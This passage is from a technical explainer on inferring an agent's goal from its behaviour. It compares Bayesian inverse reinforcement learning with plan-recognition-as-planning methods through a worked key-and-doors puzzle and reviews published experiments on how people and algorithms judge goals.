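# Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour: full policy computation and bounded online planning

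## What an observer must compute to infer a goal

Goal inference means using an agent's behaviour to work out what it is trying to achieve. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program. Cognitive scientists study goal inference because people do it constantly and with little apparent effort. Computer scientists, who mostly call it goal recognition, study it because a machine meant to help someone needs some idea of that person's goal.

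In most mathematical treatments, an observer begins with a list of candidate goals, works out how likely the observed actions would be under each one, and moves its belief toward the goals that make those actions likely. The second step is difficult because an agent's actions depend on how it plans as well as on its goal, so the observer needs a model of the agent's planning. Some methods use full policy computation, in which the observer solves for the best behaviour in every possible situation under every candidate goal before seeing any action. Others use bounded online planning, in which the observer simulates an agent that plans a limited distance ahead, acts, and plans again, and runs the simulation only as far as the observed actions require.

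### A puzzle with one key and three doors

The following sections use one small example. An agent stands at a junction with one key. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. Door A leads to a store room with two more keys. A blue gem is behind two doors, B1 and then B2. A red gem can be reached without opening a door. From the junction, the agent can open A, open B1, or move toward the red gem. Opening a door takes one step and does not move the agent.

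The red gem is three steps away. The shortest plan for the blue gem takes eight: open A, step into the store room, pick up the two keys, step back to the junction, open B1, step through it, open B2, and step through to the gem. An agent that opens B1 first has used its only key while the spares are still behind A. It can still reach the red gem in three steps, but it can no longer reach the blue gem. A state from which a goal can never be reached is called a dead end.

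The agent opens B1. Which gem did it want?

An agent that wants the red gem has wasted a step, and one that wants the blue gem has ruined its chances of getting it. Most people would probably still say the agent wants the blue gem. The puzzle is a simplified version of Doors, Keys & Gems, a maze game that Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) used in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* to test Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), their algorithm for bounded online planning. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed people an agent that wasted its key in much the same way, and the viewers concluded that it wanted the gem it had just put out of its own reach.

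The 2020 SIPS paper also explains why goal inference matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people actually want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that autonomous systems may eventually need to understand human goals accurately. Such systems would have to recognise that people routinely fail, and "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired". Suppose a household robot watches the agent open B1, sees that the agent can now get only the red gem, and concludes that it wanted red. The robot will then clear the way to the wrong gem, when it could have solved the problem by handing over one spare key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that governments and security agencies could use the technology for surveillance and manipulation. Alignment still motivates research in this area. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026)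 studies games in which a human knows the goal and a robot has to infer it before it can assist well.

### States, actions and Bayes' rule

A state is a description of the whole situation at one moment, an action is something the agent can do in it, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, adds that the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. In the puzzle, the state must record the agent's location, which keys it holds, which doors are open and what remains in the store room. Location alone is not enough, because an agent at the junction with a key has different prospects from one there without a key. Every action in the puzzle has one certain outcome, but in golf, an example from *Action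 understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), the same shot can end up in several places, so the transition rule must spread probability over them.

A goal is a condition that some states meet, such as "the agent has the blue gem". *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines the observer's problem as ranking a finite set of candidate goals, or assigning each a probability, given a planning domain (the available actions and their effects), an initial state and an ordered sequence of observed actions.

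Bayes' rule supplies the probabilities. For a candidate goal g,

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(actions | g)

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to": the observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The first factor, the prior, is the probability of the goal before the agent has done anything. The second, the likelihood, is the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted as this one did. Baker and colleagues used the rule to model how people judge the goals of figures moving through simple mazes.

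With equal priors on the two gems, the puzzle comes down to a single ratio:

P(blue | opens B1) / P(red | opens B1) = P(opens B1 | blue) / P(opens B1 | red)

If agents that want blue open B1 twice as often as agents that want red, the observer should give blue a probability of two thirds. This holds whatever the absolute rates are, so a blunder that is rare under both goals can still be strong evidence if it is much rarer under one than under the other.

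This is the advantage of using probabilities rather than testing only whether a goal is possible. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that picks up an onion, chops it, and then picks up a plate before going on with its soup. A recogniser that keeps a goal only when some plan for it contains all the observed actions will rule out soup if the soup recipes in its model never mention a plate. In the puzzle, the same test eliminates blue at once, because no plan that starts by using the only key on B1 ends at the blue gem.

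The formulation rests on assumptions. *WoRD* (2026), a paper on inferring where a moving agent is heading, lists several that are common in the field: the observer knows the finite set of goals, the environment stays fixed, and the agent moves with some purpose, if not always optimally, and takes no account of being watched. The last of these fails when a person deliberately acts to show a helper what they want, which is the sort of behaviour that interests Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. Goals can also change partway. Baker and colleagues built one model in which the agent may switch goals after any action and another in which it may pursue a subgoal on the way. A woman who suddenly turns and runs back down the street might therefore have changed her mind or just finished an errand. In the puzzle the agent keeps a single goal, so a change of mind cannot explain B1.

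### Why the likelihood is the hard part

The prior is a short list of numbers, which experimenters often set equal. Sometimes they have better information. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) had observers guess which word an agent was spelling with lettered blocks, and based the prior on how common each word is in English. Once the prior is set, the remaining challenge is to calculate the likelihood, as Zhang and colleagues say of their own model.

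Suppose the agent had opened A instead. There is no gem behind A, but opening it is still excellent evidence for blue. The observer can know that only by working through the chain from the store room to the spare keys to the two doors. Inferring the goal is hard because the observer has to solve the agent's planning problem for each candidate goal.

A simpler way to get a likelihood is to assume that the agent wants whatever it last moved toward. Baker and colleagues tested this rule against their planning models and noted that the predictions are similar for many paths, so they had to design more complicated trajectories to tell them apart. The rule fails in the case of door A, because the right first move for reaching the blue gem goes nowhere near it. An observer could also estimate the likelihood from records of past behaviour. That takes a large dataset, whereas a planning model can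 make predictions for a maze that nobody has walked through.

However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that planning is often intractable, even before anyone tries to invert it to infer a goal. This is partly because each feature of the state multiplies the number of possible states. Ten doors that can each be open or shut give 1,024 combinations, before counting where the agent might stand or which keys it might hold.

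There is also a difficulty that no amount of computing power removes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a planner as a function that turns a goal (in their terms, a reward function) into behaviour. The likelihood is then a sum over all the planners the agent might have:

P(behaviour | goal) = Σ P(behaviour | goal, planner) × P(planner)

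The left-hand side is undefined without the last term, the probability of each planner, and the observer cannot infer that term from the behaviour. Opening B1 is equally consistent with an agent that wants the blue gem but plans badly and an agent that plans perfectly but wants the blue gem to stay where it is. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. The observer must therefore assume something about how the agent plans. Full policy computation and bounded online planning are two such assumptions, and they require different amounts of computation.

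### Plans, policies and noisy choice

A plan is a sequence of actions from the current state. The eight-step route to the blue gem is a plan, and its first three steps are a partial plan, which stops before the goal. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including states the agent may never visit. A policy for the blue gem therefore specifies what to do at the junction and even halfway down the corridor to the red gem.

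A planner compares actions using Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible to reach the goal. This value is usually defined in one of two ways. The first gives the agent a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives, so the value is minus the number of steps. The second gives a reward of 1 on arrival and discounts it, so that a reward k steps from now is worth γ^(k−1), where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives on the third step is worth 0.81. The choice affects how bad a dead end is. Its value is minus infinity with step penalties, because they never stop, but zero with discounting, which may be only slightly less than the value of a reward far in the future.

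An agent that always took a best action would never open B1, whichever gem it wanted. Both likelihoods would be zero and Bayes' rule would ask the observer to divide zero by zero. So the model has to allow for mistakes, and the commonest way to do this is Boltzmann choice, also known as softmax:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

with Q computed for goal g and the sum running over all the actions a′ available in s. Better actions are exponentially more probable, and worse ones remain possible. The parameter β sets how reliable the agent is. At zero it picks at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. When β is 1 and two actions differ in value by 1, the agent takes the better one about 2.7 times as often. Other papers write α for β, or use its inverse and call it a temperature. An agent that chooses in this way is Boltzmann-rational, and Bayesian inverse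 reinforcement learning, the main example of full policy computation, takes the formula as its likelihood.

A planner that cannot examine every state needs a way to choose which ones to examine. A heuristic helps by estimating the remaining distance from a state to a goal. In a maze, it might be the walking distance if all the doors are ignored, which is quick to compute and often fairly accurate. Alanqary and colleagues assumed this heuristic for their simulated agents because it is sometimes wrong. It treats a gem behind two locked doors as if it were a short walk away, so an agent that relies on it occasionally fails to account for the keys.

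### Three questions inside one contrast

The contrast between full policy computation and bounded online planning bundles together three things that can vary separately.

An observer can solve for every candidate goal in advance, or wait for an action and compute only what is needed to score it. The answer need not be approximate if the observer waits. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) computed the values of optimal plans on demand for the observed states and actions, and reused earlier searches to speed up later ones.

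The simulated agent may search until it finds an optimal plan, or it may have a search budget, which limits how many states it can examine before it has to act. An agent with a small budget may stop searching before it discovers that B2 needs a second key.

Then there is the matter of where the agent's errors enter. Alanqary and colleagues offer a homely illustration. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys has probably made a slip in acting. Someone who gets all the way to the bus stop first has more likely made a mistake in planning. In the mathematics, the two kinds of error belong to different factors of the likelihood. Let pᵢ be the agent's plan at step i, which the observer cannot see. Leaving out the transition probabilities, which do not depend on the goal,

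P(actions | g) = Σ ∏ P(pᵢ | sᵢ, pᵢ₋₁, g) × P(aᵢ | sᵢ, pᵢ)

where the product ∏ runs over the steps and the sum Σ over all the plans the agent might have had in mind. Randomness in the first factor means that agents with the same goal can form different plans, some of them poor. Randomness in the second means that an agent can have a perfectly good plan and fail to follow it. With Boltzmann choice over optimal values, all the randomness is in the second factor. In the 2020 SIPS model it is all in the first: search is noisy and its budget random, but the agent then does exactly what its plan prescribes.

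Published models occupy several of the possible combinations.

| Model | When planning happens | How completely | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | In advance | To the optimum | Actions |
| Ying and colleagues | On demand | To the optimum | Actions |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024 | On demand | Within a budget | Actions, plus whatever the short search misjudges |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2020 | On demand | Within a budget | Plans |
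| Alanqary and colleagues | On demand | Within a budget | Goals, plans and actions |

The first and fourth rows differ in every column, so if the model in the fourth row turns out faster or more accurate than the one in the first, we cannot tell from that result alone which difference was responsible. The intermediate rows help to identify it.

Where errors enter, shown in the last column, matters a good deal for the puzzle. If they enter only through actions, opening B1 is a mistake under either goal, and the observer has to work out which goal makes that mistake more likely. If they enter through plans, the agent may have opened B1 deliberately, because it wanted the blue gem and had not yet thought past the first door in its way to the second. An agent with a short-sighted plan for the red gem would have no reason to open a door.

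## Solving for an optimal policy for every candidate goal

In full policy computation, the observer solves for every candidate goal in advance and stores the solutions in a table. When the agent acts, the observer only has to look up the probability of that action under each goal, which takes almost no computation. But the table has to cover every state the agent might reach, and the agent will never visit most of them.

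### Building the table

The observer starts with the discounted form of reward: 1 on arrival at the goal, where the task ends, and 0 otherwise. Let V(s) be the discounted reward an agent in state s can expect if it acts as well as possible. Then

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ V(s′)]

V(s) = max Q(s, a)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, R(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′, and the maximum is over the actions available in s. The equations are circular, since the value of each state depends on the values of its neighbours. Value iteration solves them by setting every V to zero, then repeatedly sweeping through all the states, recalculating each value from those of the previous sweep, until the values settle.

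For the red gem in the puzzle, the first sweep gives a value of 1 to the state one step from the gem, the second gives 0.9 to the state two steps away, and the third gives 0.81 to the junction. Values spread outward from the goal by one step per sweep, so the junction gets no value for the blue gem until the eighth sweep. If actions had random outcomes, the values would gradually approach their final levels, and the observer would have to decide when they were close enough to stop.

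Boltzmann choice, with the reliability parameter β now written α, turns these values into a policy for each goal, π(a | s, g). After the agent has taken actions a₁ to aₜ in states s₁ to sₜ, the observer's belief is

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × π(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

Each new action multiplies each goal's running total by one number from the table.

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting perfectly, but the formula has the agent choosing imperfectly at every step. A Boltzmann-rational agent therefore evaluates its options without accounting for the mistakes it may make later.

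### What the table implies about door B1

In their 2020 experiments, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method's inferences with people's. For that comparison they set γ to 0.9 and α to 5, choosing this α because it gave probabilities in a range closer to the human ones. The calculation below applies the same settings to the puzzle, with three actions at the junction.

| Action at the junction | Q for red | Probability if red | Q for blue | Probability if blue |
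|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open A | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.29 | 0.9⁷ = 0.478 | 0.58 |
| Open B1 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Step toward red | 0.9² = 0.810 | 0.43 | 0.9⁹ = 0.387 | 0.37 |

An agent that wants red reaches it on the third step if it walks toward it, and on the fourth if it opens either door first. An agent that wants blue reaches it on the eighth step if it opens A, and on the tenth if it starts toward red and turns back. If the agent that wants blue opens B1, it reaches a dead end, which is worth nothing.

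The observer calculates the probability of B1 under red by dividing exp(5 × 0.729), about 38.3, by the total for all three actions, about 134, which gives 0.286. Under blue, the same calculation is 1 / 18.9, or about 0.053. With equal priors, the posterior probability of red is 0.286 / (0.286 + 0.053), or about 84 per cent.

Most people would say blue. The table gives red because it treats the behaviour as a mistake under either goal and favours the goal for which the mistake loses less. An agent that wants red has lost one step, while an agent that wants blue can no longer reach it. No positive value of α puts blue ahead. Red gets 57 per cent at α = 1 and more than 99.9 per cent at α = 20. With step penalties, which make a dead end infinitely bad, the observer rules blue out.

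### How discounting favours nearer goals

Discounting also distorts inferences when the agent makes no mistake. Suppose an agent in a corridor can walk forward or wait, with one gem three steps ahead and another ten steps ahead. It walks forward, which is the best action for either gem, so the observer should learn nothing about which gem it wants.

For the nearer gem, walking is worth 0.81 and waiting 0.729. For the farther one, the values are 0.387 and 0.349. Boltzmann choice depends on the gap between the two values, which is about half as large for the farther gem. With α at 5, an agent that wants the nearer gem walks forward with probability 0.60, and one that wants the farther gem with probability 0.55. The observer therefore gives the nearer gem a probability of 52 per cent after one step and 55 per cent after two, even though both steps brought the agent closer to both gems.

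Wasting a step when the goal is k steps away lowers the agent's discounted return by γ^(k−1) × (1 − γ), which shrinks as k grows. At 30 steps the difference is less than 0.005, so under the model the agent walks or waits almost at random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues saw this effect in one of their mazes. The probability of the red gem rose during the first eight steps only because moving right was more probable for an agent that wanted red than for one that wanted either of the more distant gems.

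Step costs remove the bias, because a wasted step adds the same penalty at any distance from the goal. This is a reason to prefer step costs in environments without dead ends.

But this bias does not produce the answer in the puzzle. With γ at 0.99, distance hardly matters, and red still gets more than 98 per cent. Heavier discounting lowers red's share because it makes the blue gem less valuable, so giving it up is a smaller loss.

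### From rewards to goals

The method is usually called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (BIRL), a name that comes from a harder problem than choosing among a few goals. Inverse reinforcement learning means recovering an agent's whole reward function, which can assign any number to any state. Many reward functions usually explain the same behaviour, so *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposes that the observer keep a probability distribution over them instead of picking one. The paper assumes that the agent tries to maximise its total reward and follows a fixed policy, and it uses Boltzmann choice as the likelihood of the agent's actions. It describes α as the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well.

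An observer with two candidate goals only has to solve two planning problems. If the candidates are all the reward functions over N states, each one is a point in an N-dimensional space, and no observer can solve for all of them. Ramachandran and Amir therefore sampled reward functions using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits them in proportion to their posterior probability. At each step, the algorithm proposes a slightly different reward function and accepts or rejects it by comparing its posterior probability with that of the current one. This comparison depends on the optimal values for the proposed function, so the algorithm must solve a new planning problem at every step.

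Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, changes the rewards only slightly at each step, so it can reuse the current optimal policy instead of computing a new one from scratch. It first evaluates that policy under the proposed rewards, which takes only linear algebra. If no action in any state does better than the one the policy prescribes, the policy is still optimal. Otherwise the algorithm revises it, usually in a few rounds. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, with a uniform prior and suitably scaled rewards, the number of steps required grows roughly with N², where N is the number of states. That can still be a lot of steps, since N² is a million for 1,000 states.

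Their tests used randomly generated problems of 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of simulated agent. One had learned a nearly optimal policy by trial and error, and the other maximised its reward over slightly fewer future steps than the full horizon. For both agents, BIRL recovered the true rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm that returns a single reward function. The test with the second agent is an early case in which the observer assumed full foresight and the agent had slightly less.

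Ramachandran and Amir also tried adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure and the state records facts such as whether the agent has a key and whether a door is locked. They gave the observer a prior under which similar states tend to have similar rewards, reasoning that whether a door is locked does not matter once the agent has the treasure. This prior did significantly better than priors that treated each state separately.

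For goal inference, the observer can drop the random walk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their version of BIRL a short list of rewards, one for each goal, ran value iteration on each and computed the posterior exactly. The puzzle calculation uses this form of BIRL.

### How well the method matches people

Psychologists had meanwhile arrived at much the same calculation by studying how people understand each other's actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, treated this understanding as inverting a planning model, and tried the idea in a simple animated world. Their 2009 paper tested it quantitatively. Their models penalised each step in proportion to its length instead of discounting a reward on arrival, so they do not have the bias toward nearer goals.

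In the first experiment, 16 people watched a circle, described as an alien, move around a 17-by-9 grid. The grid held three marked goals and a wall, which in some versions had a gap. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings on 99 clips with the predictions of their changing-goal and subgoal models, a model with a single fixed goal, and the simple rule that the agent wants whatever it last moved toward.

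The viewers reasoned about routes the agent had not taken. When the wall had a gap and the agent walked around the wall anyway, they thought it less likely to want the goal beyond the gap, since it could have gone straight through. They did not draw this inference from the same walk when the wall was solid. A full set of policies reproduces this pattern easily because it includes the value of the shortcut the agent did not take.

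Even so, the fixed-goal model fitted worst of the four. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.82, against 0.93 for the subgoal model, 0.96 for the simple rule and 0.97 for the changing-goal model. Some of the agents went around the wall as if heading for one goal and then turned toward another. Under the fixed-goal model, such a turn can only be noise, so the model fitted best with β at 0.5, which implies a very unreliable agent. The changing-goal model fitted best with β at 2.

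The simple rule agrees with the planning models on most paths, but it failed when a clip's latest steps were ambiguous and its earlier ones were not. After an agent had gone around a wall with a gap in it, viewers rated one goal nearly twice as likely as another, while the rule gave them about equal probability.

The other two experiments separated the models more sharply. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people longer stretches of movement and asked what the agent had wanted at an earlier moment. The changing-goal model correlated with their answers at 0.95 and the fixed-goal model at 0.57. Then 23 people watched an agent reach its goal by one or more routes and predicted which way it would go from a new starting point. The subgoal model correlated best with their predictions, at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for each of the other two models and −0.03 for the fixed-goal model.

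The models that achieved these impressive correlations planned in the same way as the worst model and differed from it only in the goals they allowed. The results are therefore strong evidence that people think in terms of plans and flexible goals, but weaker evidence that people assume optimal planning with occasional slips, because the mazes gave the agent little opportunity to plan badly. The walls never moved and there were no keys, so the state was just the agent's location, and there were at most 153 locations. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may navigate nearly optimally and expect others to do the same. An agent would have more opportunity to plan badly in a maze where it could waste its only key.

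### When it pays to solve everything first

Value iteration on a list of goals takes roughly

goals × sweeps × states × actions

updates, and each update takes longer if an action can have many outcomes. After that, each observed action costs one lookup per goal.

This takes little computation in the small mazes. The subgoal model in the last of those experiments allowed any of 136 squares to be a goal or a subgoal, so it needed a policy for reaching each one. With nine actions per square, one sweep over all these policies takes about 166,000 updates, which a computer can do in a moment.

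Computing the table becomes more worthwhile the more often the observer uses it. A robot that works in one kitchen for years can compute a policy for each likely goal once, then use those policies to infer people's goals over thousands of meals. The policies cover every state, so it doesn't matter where each person starts. If the layout changes, the observer must recompute the policies, because the values depend on what each action does, but adding a goal takes only one more run of value iteration.

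Computing a full policy also helps when outcomes are random. If wind blows a golfer's shot off course, an observer who has worked out only the original plan has to compute a new one. A policy already gives the action that a golfer with a given goal would take from the rough or the bunker, and the observer has already averaged over possible outcomes in computing it.

The trouble is the number of states, which multiplies with each new feature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested four domains. A taxi problem on a small grid had 125 states. Doors, Keys & Gems and a game of stacking lettered blocks to spell words each had about 100,000. A computer-security problem, in which an intruder can mount various attacks on up to ten servers, had about 10³⁰. At a billion updates a second, a single sweep of the security problem would take more than 30 trillion years, even with just one action per state.

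Standard value iteration often failed to converge on these domains after a million iterations, so the researchers used an asynchronous version, which updates randomly chosen states instead of sweeping through them all. In Doors, Keys & Gems, the values still had not converged after 250,000 iterations. They had not spread from the gems to the states where the agent was, so every action there had the same value under every goal. The agent's actions therefore gave no evidence about its goal, and the observer's belief stayed flat.

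They also ran a version in which value iteration updated only the states that the test trajectories would visit, which a real observer could not know in advance. In this version, 10,000 iterations were enough to produce policies that reached the goals. (A later section gives the running times.) Most of the effort in full policy computation evidently goes into states that the agent never visits, and several attempts to reduce the computation try to leave those states out.

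### Cheaper approximations

How and Michini (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, judged the original BIRL algorithm too inefficient for "even moderate problem sizes", partly because it infers a reward for every state from demonstrations that cover only a few. Their version concentrates on states similar to those the demonstrator visited. It converged substantially faster than the original and produced equally good solutions.

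Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, went further and replaced the full solution with real-time dynamic programming, which updates values along simulated runs instead of across the whole state space. He also treated a demonstration as a series of simple subgoals, which the algorithm finds automatically. In one experiment, a person carried a switched-off quadrotor helicopter by hand. The algorithm reduced the movement to four subgoals, and a quadrotor then flew the route.

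A heuristic can also determine which states to explore. SoftStar, an algorithm from 2015 that Monfort (2017) describes in *Methods in Large Scale Inverse Optimal Control*, combines A* search with maximum-entropy inverse optimal control. A* first explores the states with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost remaining. In the maximum-entropy approach, a path's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises, and computing these probabilities exactly requires accounting for every path. SoftStar searches forward from the start, guided by a heuristic that never overestimates the remaining cost, and works backward to estimate values for the states it has reached. At the edge of the explored region, it uses the heuristic in place of the true values. Because the heuristic never overestimates, the algorithm can bound the resulting error. Monfort tested it on the pen strokes of handwritten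 characters and the decisions of professional footballers with the ball.

In the puzzle, a search for the red gem using walking distance as the heuristic could leave most of what lies behind the doors unexplored. Reaching the blue gem would still require the long detour through the store room.

Another approach is to change the problem into one with easier equations. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, worked with a class of problems in which the agent does not pick from a list of actions. It chooses the probabilities of the next states directly, and pays a price for departing from the passive dynamics, which are what would happen if it exerted no control. Let v(x) be the lowest expected cost of finishing from state x, q(x) the cost of being there, p the passive dynamics, and z(x) = exp(−v(x)). Then

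z(x) = exp(−q(x)) × Σ p(x′ | x) z(x′)

Without the maximum, the problem becomes a set of linear equations, one for each state, which a computer can solve directly. The best policy moves to x′ with probability proportional to p(x′ | x) z(x′), so some randomness is optimal and the values already allow for it. The agent therefore no longer plans as if it will never slip again. This doesn't help with door B1, because z is zero in a dead end and the observer would rule out blue.

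Dvijotham and Todorov also avoided the planning problem. Their algorithm, OptV, fits the values to the observed moves, which is a convex problem and so has no false optima, and then calculates the costs from the equation above. On grid worlds it was faster than three earlier algorithms at every size they tried, and about 20 times faster than the maximum-entropy method, which they showed to be a special case of their framework. The answers were approximate because they had translated the grids from ordinary decision problems into the linear form. The recovered policy's cost was 6 per cent higher than the best policy's on a grid of size 9, and 0.3 per cent higher on a grid of size 40.

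Those tests supplied the exact frequency with which an optimal agent visits each state, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. An observer trying to infer a goal from three or four actions lacks this information and would have to go back to solving the linear equations once for each goal. This is quicker than value iteration but still involves every state.

Bajgar, Abate and Gatsis (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar reversal to BIRL. PolicyWalk proposes rewards and has to plan to find their values. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes values and works out which rewards would produce them, a far simpler calculation:

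R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

It is also easy to differentiate, so the algorithm can use the slope of the posterior to choose better steps. ValueWalk scaled better than PolicyWalk on problems with discrete states. On problems with continuous states, it captured the posterior more accurately than AVRIL, the previous leading method.

This removes the repeated planning that made BIRL slow in 2007, but only for an observer who is looking for an unknown reward function. An observer with a list of candidate goals already has the rewards and must compute the values from them, which is the step ValueWalk avoids, once for every goal.

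## Recomputing an optimal plan at every observed step

An observer can avoid solving for every state by planning only from the states the agent reaches. In plan recognition as planning (PRP), the observer runs an ordinary planner for each candidate goal and computes how much the observed actions add to the cost of reaching it. The planner has no search budget and plans all the way to the goal each time. In the standard form of the method, each plan is optimal.

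### Keeping the goals that fit an optimal plan

Most earlier recognition programs matched the agent's actions against a plan library, a collection of known plans, usually written by hand. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a planner. Let c(g) be the cost of the best plan for goal g, and c(g, O) the cost of the best plan for g that includes the observed actions O in order. Their observer keeps g as a possible goal if the two costs are equal, meaning that some optimal plan for g includes all the observed actions in order.

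Planners do not normally accept observations as input, so Ramírez and Geffner wrote them into the planning problem. They gave each observed action a marker that becomes true only if the earlier observed actions have happened, and added the markers to the goal. Any plan that achieves the enlarged goal must include the observed actions in order.

In one example, an agent rearranges six lettered blocks and may be spelling "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes 14 moves. The agent lifts T off A, lifts R off E, then picks T up again. Only "tray" has a 14-move plan containing all three actions, so the observer discards the other two words.

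The test is unforgiving, however. A single wasted move can eliminate every goal on the list, including the true one.

### From a filter to a probability

Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) turned the test into a likelihood. The observer now compares the best plan that includes the observations with the best plan that does not, whose cost is c(g, not O):

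P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(β [c(g, O) − c(g, not O)]))

As before, a larger β means a more reliable agent. If the observed actions make reaching the goal less efficient, their probability under that goal falls.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that takes an indirect route across a grid, where straight moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost √2. After six steps, the lowest-cost route to goal A that includes those steps costs about 11.2, and the lowest-cost route that does not include them costs about 8.1. For goal C, the difference is only 0.8. With β at 1, the observed steps have a probability of 0.04 under A and 0.30 under C. The 2009 test would have rejected every goal, because the agent's path was not optimal for any of them.

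Comparing c(g, O) with c(g, not O) can distinguish goals that a comparison with c(g) would treat alike. Suppose an agent that cannot move diagonally takes a step up, and its possible goals are straight above it, above and to the left, and above and to the right. The step lies on an optimal route to all three, so c(g, O) equals c(g) for each. But an agent heading straight up had no other optimal first move, while an agent heading for either of the other goals could just as well have started sideways. The step is therefore better evidence for the goal straight above, and only the comparison with c(g, not O) reflects this.

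The formula is also approximate, because it counts only one best plan that includes the observations and one that doesn't, even when several are equally good. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one includes the observations, the formula gives the observations a probability of a half, when a quarter would be more reasonable.

### The puzzle under a simpler formula

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a simpler version as a benchmark for SIPS. The observer first finds an optimal plan for each goal from the starting state. After every step, it finds an optimal plan from the current state to each goal and joins it to the actions the agent has already taken. With equal priors,

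P(g | actions) ∝ exp(−β × extra cost)

where the extra cost is the length of the joined plan minus the length of the original optimal plan. The table applies this to the agent's first action in the puzzle, with β at 1.

| First action | Extra steps if red | Extra steps if blue | Probability of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open A | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Step toward red | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| Open B1 | 1 | No plan exists | 0% |

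For door A, the formula gives the sensible answer, and the observer doesn't need a table of values for the whole maze. The formula also avoids discounting's bias toward nearer goals because it counts steps.

The inference at door B1 is worse than with full policy computation, which gave red 84 per cent. Here red gets 100 per cent for any positive β, because blue's extra cost is infinite, which always gives a probability of zero. The agent's later actions cannot change this, since blue stays out of reach. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, the method assumes that a plan to every goal always exists. It allows for wasteful plans, but only if they succeed.

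The 2010 formula can give the opposite answer. Ramírez and Geffner allow the observer to miss some of the agent's actions, so a plan fits the observation "opens B1" if it opens B1 at any point. Every plan for blue, including the eight-step one, does so. The probability of the observation is therefore 1 under blue and 0.27 under red, which gives blue a probability of 79 per cent. This result is possible only because the formula allows for an unseen trip to the store room. An observer that watched from the beginning knows there was no such trip, and has to set the probability of blue back to zero.

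### How much planning this takes

With the benchmark formula, the observer solves one planning problem per goal at the start and one more per goal after each step. For ten goals and 20 steps, that is 210 problems. The 2010 formula requires two new plans per goal at each step, or 400 in the same example, because both of the plan costs it uses depend on what the agent has done so far.

Each of these problems can be hard. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) states that finding the best plan that fits the observations is at worst PSPACE-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of a PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time.

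In practice, a good heuristic lets the planner ignore most of the states. A* never has to expand a state whose estimated total cost exceeds the cost of the best plan. Ramírez and Geffner tested a computer-security problem with up to 20 servers, similar to the one that was far too large for value iteration. Their optimal planner took at most about three minutes on average to solve all 30 planning problems for 15 goals.

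The saving depends on the heuristic. If the heuristic ignores doors, the planner has to rule out many short routes to the blue gem before it can confirm that the best one takes eight steps. Dead ends can require even more search. Once B1 is open, the agent cannot get to the blue gem, but a planner whose heuristic does not detect this must search every state the agent can still reach to establish it. In a large maze, the search could cover much of the state space that the method is meant to avoid.

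Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the amount of computation grows when the agent moves away from most of the candidate goals, because the observer keeps computing longer plans for goals that look less and less likely.

### Planning less often

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, show that the observer can usually replace c(g, not O) with c(g), which it needs to compute only once. The two costs differ only when every optimal plan includes the observed actions, as with the goal straight above the agent. Otherwise, some optimal plan omits them, so the best plan without them has the same cost, c(g). Using c(g) took less than half the time.

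In navigation problems they go further. The cost of the route so far is the same for every goal, so it has no effect on the ranking. To rank the goals, the observer needs only

c(current location, g) − c(start, g)

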